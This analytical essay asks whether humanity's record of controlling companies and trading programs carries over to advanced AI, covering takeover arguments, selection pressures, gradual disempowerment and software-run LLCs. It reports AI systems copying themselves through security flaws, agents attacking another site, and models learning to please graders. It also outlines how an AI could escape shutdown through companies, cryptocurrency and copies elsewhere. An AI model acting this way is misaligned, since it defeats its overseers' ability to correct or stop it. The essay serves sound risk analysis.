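People have so far kept or regained control of the companies and trading programs they created, although Britain took most of a century to bring the East India Company under control. Whether this record is reassuring about advanced AI depends on what made control possible.

### Putting companies into the argument

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out, in three steps, the usual argument for expecting AI to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad.

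1. Superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, because systems that pursue goals are useful and because training may produce such systems by accident.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous. Nobody knows how to write down everything people value, or how to make a trained system adopt a particular goal. A bad goal may also look useful for a while. A system that maximises a company's revenue could serve the company well until it is powerful enough to pursue revenue at everyone's expense.
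3. Systems with such goals will take control of the future, either suddenly, through inventions that people cannot match, or gradually, by acquiring money and influence.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Companies often behave as if they had goals, and those goals differ from humanity's. A large company can design things that no individual could, and it can gather far more wealth than most people. The same reasoning therefore implies that companies will eventually destroy humanity or take control of its future. Hardly anyone believes this, so the argument proves too much.

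An argument for AI risk that also implies companies should have destroyed the world needs correcting, but it may still be right about AI. Grace offers possible reasons why companies have not destroyed the world, such as that they consist of people or are not clever or consistent enough. If those are the reasons, the argument must include them and show that AI is different. Similarly, someone who warns that a new drug is dangerous because it raises the heart rate has to explain why coffee is safe. If the drug adds 100 beats a minute and coffee adds 5, the warning stands, but it now depends on the size of the effect. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no good grounds for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

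She also doubts that intelligence alone brings power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American has money, rights and the benefit of knowledge that other people built up. AI systems can read much of that knowledge, but people decide what rights to give them. If owners keep everything their systems earn, the systems cannot grow rich as an ambitious employee can.

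### How companies differ from a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky had listed the differences years earlier in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped found. A company can far outdo its best employee only on work that many people can share. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one engineer. But if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move.

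Hiring more people does not make the people in a company think faster, but software is not limited to human speed. Over a weekend, while the regulator's office is closed, a program that works a hundred times as fast as a person could do what would take a person 200 days.

Companies are also poor at improving how they think. They cannot redesign their employees' brains, and few use even simple aids such as internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions like whether a project will finish on time. AI developers can change a system's design and training, and already use their models to help build the next ones. They can also run many copies of a good system, whereas a growing company has to hire people who misunderstand one another and have their own plans.

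The people in a company limit what it will do. Suppose murdering a rival's chief executive would bring a company $1 billion. The manager who arranged it would risk life in prison in return for a bonus, and most managers would refuse even without that risk. A plan that would kill everyone, including the company's own staff and shareholders, would meet far more resistance. Yudkowsky adds that companies live among governments, customers and other companies that are as capable as they are. An AI that improved itself quickly might become far more capable than all its rivals.

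AI systems can already work quickly and be copied, but the idea that one developer will gain a runaway lead is a prediction. If AI improves steadily, a developer two months ahead of its nearest rival will stay about two months ahead. That lead becomes decisive only if AI can make years' worth of progress in those two months.

Even without a sudden leap, AI has a clearer route than companies do to becoming stronger than the rest of humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, employs about one in 4,000 of the world's people, and coordinating its staff would become harder if it grew. Developers, however, keep making AI more capable because their customers keep setting it harder tasks. If one party wins an election because of its advertising program, the other party will want a better one. The good behaviour of today's systems is therefore limited evidence of how later ones will behave.

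As AI systems became stronger, the rest of the world would too. One soldier with a machine gun could have beaten a crowd of medieval peasants, but no soldier today can conquer a town alone, because other soldiers also have machine guns and few want to join a coup. People could similarly use some AI systems to restrain others. This would fail if the systems worked together against people, which might be easier for copies of one model than for soldiers with different loyalties.

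Companies also make the record of control look better than it is, because they are not the most powerful organisations people have built. Governments have murdered and starved millions, and some have enough nuclear weapons to destroy most of the world's large cities. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and reported it as a malfunction. Companies do not have nuclear arsenals, mainly because governments would never allow it. The East India Company had a large army and used it to conquer much of India. The good record of companies comes largely from organisations that stronger ones supervised. It is somewhat reassuring that no government has ruled the whole world or lasted for ever, but every government has also depended on people who, like Petrov, could use their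 own judgement.

### Which restraints apply to AI

People have controlled companies and trading programs mainly through six restraints. The table compares how well these restraints work for AI systems as of December 2026.

| Restraint | Companies | Trading programs | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| They need people's work | Yes, at every level | Yes, to build, fund and maintain them | Yes, for money, hardware and most important decisions |
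| The state can withdraw their legal status | Yes | They have none, but their owners need permission to trade | They have none, and their owners hold the property |
| Someone is personally liable | Yes, though prosecutors may charge only the company | Yes, but less clearly if the program learned the behaviour | As for trading programs, with less settled law |
| Rivals are about as strong | Yes, and governments are stronger | Yes | Yes, though many users share a few models |
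| Overseers can act in time | Often, but it may take years | Yes, because exchanges halt trading automatically | Sometimes, because agents pass no single checkpoint |
| The off switch works | Yes, by dissolving the company | Yes | Yes on the owner's computers, but not for copies elsewhere |

People still make most of the important decisions. In the Bank of England's October survey, hardly any financial firms had given AI agents broad autonomy. The law also treats AI as its owner's tool. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a passenger the chatbot had misled. Liability will restrain owners much less if courts excuse them whenever a system learns something nobody planned.

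AI is harder to oversee than trading programs, whose orders all go through an exchange. An AI agent may send emails, edit code and buy services on thousands of websites. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich contrast AI with nuclear power. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few known failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in too many ways to list in advance.

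For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to an exchange is the data centre where it runs, since the owner can cut the power. Cutting the power does not stop a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or one that has copied itself elsewhere. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws. Containment has also failed at OpenAI, one of the leading developers, whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

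The record of control carries over fairly well to an AI system that stays on its owner's computers, owns nothing and works at a pace that someone can follow. It is weak evidence about a system that meets none of these conditions. Most systems in use today meet them, but only because people set them up that way, and competition may give people reasons to change this.

### Selection without a plan

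Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition could erode human control even if no AI system set out to escape it. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, developers base new versions on old ones, and some versions spread more widely than others. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

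Suppose some AI systems are easy to turn off, while others are so embedded in a business that turning one off would stop deliveries for a week. Companies start with 50 of each, and every year they come to doubt a fifth of each kind. They turn off all the easy ones they doubt, but only a quarter of the embedded ones they doubt. After five years, about 16 easy systems and 39 embedded ones remain. The embedded share has risen from 50 to 70 per cent, although nobody wanted AI to be harder to turn off.

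Hendrycks also expects competition to favor agents with looser rules. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. He thinks competition has already removed one safeguard by pushing developers toward neural networks, which engineers cannot read the way they could read the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue.

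Boudry and Friederich reply that we cannot tell from Lewontin's conditions alone which traits will spread. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce. People likewise decide which AI systems to copy, sell and replace, so AI is domesticated. Competition need not make a domesticated technology dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoided airlines that crashed and regulators enforced standards. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human supervision.

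Aviation is a favourable example, because a crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers. A trading program that learns to collude is also domesticated, but its owner has every reason to keep it, since other people bear the cost. Domestication gives owners what they select for, so it protects everyone else only if the law or public pressure makes owners care about the harm. A company that pollutes a river needs the same pressure before it will stop.

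### What training selects

Training provides more direct evidence. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that Price's equation, which economists apply to populations of firms, also describes this process if the population is the model's possible answers.

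Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are right, and 30 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user. If training makes right answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely, the share of answers that agree with the hint rises from 40 to 44 per cent, although nobody rewarded agreement. The within-member term in Price's equation is zero here, because whether a given answer agrees with the hint doesn't depend on which version of the model gives it.

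Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints attached. They rewarded only correct answers and measured how easily a wrong hint could change the model's answer. The equation closely matched how the model's susceptibility to wrong hints changed over 100 rounds of training.

A more worrying trait is working out what the grader wants and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests on four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. A model like this may behave well as long as it expects someone to score its work.

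These results support Hendrycks, because the traits spread without anyone choosing them. But developers set the scores, and they can sometimes predict the consequences. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rate at which a behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is multiplied by how much better than average it scores. After fitting one constant on a single training run, the developers used this to predict gains in reward across 318 runs, and the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They also correctly predicted that changing the reward would suppress misbehaviour. Developers who can predict a bad trait can select against it, but they first have to think of measuring it.

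People disagree about how long humans will control which AI systems reproduce. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people have this control, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment selects. In their exchange with Boudry, they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour. If a system fails catastrophically in one task out of a million, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Once customers give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

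Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also argues that AI has no interests of its own, because a language model does nothing until someone asks it to. That argument is less reassuring now that people give agents long, open-ended tasks. A program can also do harm without having desires, as the colluding traders showed. Both sides support a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need a measurable test for when a system has become able to evolve.

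### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did as its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions need people to function. Workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

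Suppose a government collects $900 billion of its $1 trillion revenue by taxing people's wages and spending. A protest that cuts those taxes by a tenth costs the government $90 billion. If AI companies pay $800 billion of the total instead, the same protest costs it only $20 billion. The government may also be using machines instead of people to police the streets. Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would keep people fed, but they would rely for that income on a government that had little need for their taxes or labor.

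Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil money and can use it to keep the elite and the army loyal. The evidence on these states is mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway has remained a democracy since it found oil in 1969. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions because they vote, so votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But Norway still relies on human police, and pensioners live among millions of workers who hope to retire themselves. No country has yet tested whether votes would still protect people if the state needed neither workers nor soldiers.

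### Would owners hand over control?

Owners have good reason to keep control of their companies, since they gain nothing from a fortune made by a company they no longer control. Before handing a decision to software, a board could ask a reliable AI adviser whether the board could later regain control of that decision, and refuse if not. Each board would do this out of self-interest, so boards would not need to coordinate. Owners could leave all the daily decisions to software and still keep the profits and the power to replace it.

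Kulveit and colleagues expect such caution to put firms at a competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on the market. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest all their profits. One lets software decide everything and earns 10 per cent a year, while the other has people approve each decision and earns 8 per cent. After ten years, the first will hold 55 per cent of their combined capital, but the cautious firm will still have more than doubled its own. In practice, firms' growth follows their profits much less closely than this example assumes.

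Requiring human approval is a much greater disadvantage where the fastest competitor takes everything. In the London trading races, a firm that waited for human approval would have lost every time. Armies may face the same problem, because a missile defence that waits for a general's approval may fire too late. Competition will probably push people out of such decisions first. Elsewhere, owners can stay in charge without falling too far behind their competitors. Where they cannot, a rule that binds all competitors could protect them.

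Replacing employees with AI could even give owners and directors more power. If AI had been doing the work of the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023, their threat would have been empty, and the directors who dismissed Sam Altman might have prevailed. But a director with bad intentions would be equally safe from a walkout. Power would then have passed to other people and not to AI, so the fourth premise would still be false. People also held the power in eighteenth-century Bengal, and that did not prevent starvation there.

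### Companies run by software

A company run by software could combine a corporation's legal rights with a program's speed. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law might already allow one. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a business whose owners, called members, can organise it largely as they like through a private agreement. Someone could set up an LLC, write into the agreement that the company must follow a certain program's decisions, give the company some money, and then resign as its only member. The program could then in effect own property, hire people and sue.

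Many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks the LLC's private agreement could override this rule, but other lawyers doubt that courts would accept such an arrangement.

*Algorithmic Entities* (2018), by Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, explains why governments might struggle to prevent these companies. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they charter. A company can move to another state or country, and places that earn fees from charters have little reason to turn it away, as New Jersey and Delaware showed. LoPucki expected software-run companies to do best in crime, because it is a great advantage there to have nobody who can be imprisoned. In 2021 the US Congress passed a law that made most companies report who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

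If Bayern is right, Grace's point that AI systems cannot own property is less reassuring, because a program could hold property through a company. The program would still need someone to sell it computing power. Most banks would ask who was behind the account, but the program could use cryptocurrency instead. A state could dissolve the company and seize its assets, but a program with money and a copy of itself elsewhere could set up another company the same day.

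Since 2021, Wyoming has let software manage a certain kind of LLC, but only if the underlying program can be changed. This rule keeps the company open to correction, but a founder who didn't want that could register elsewhere.
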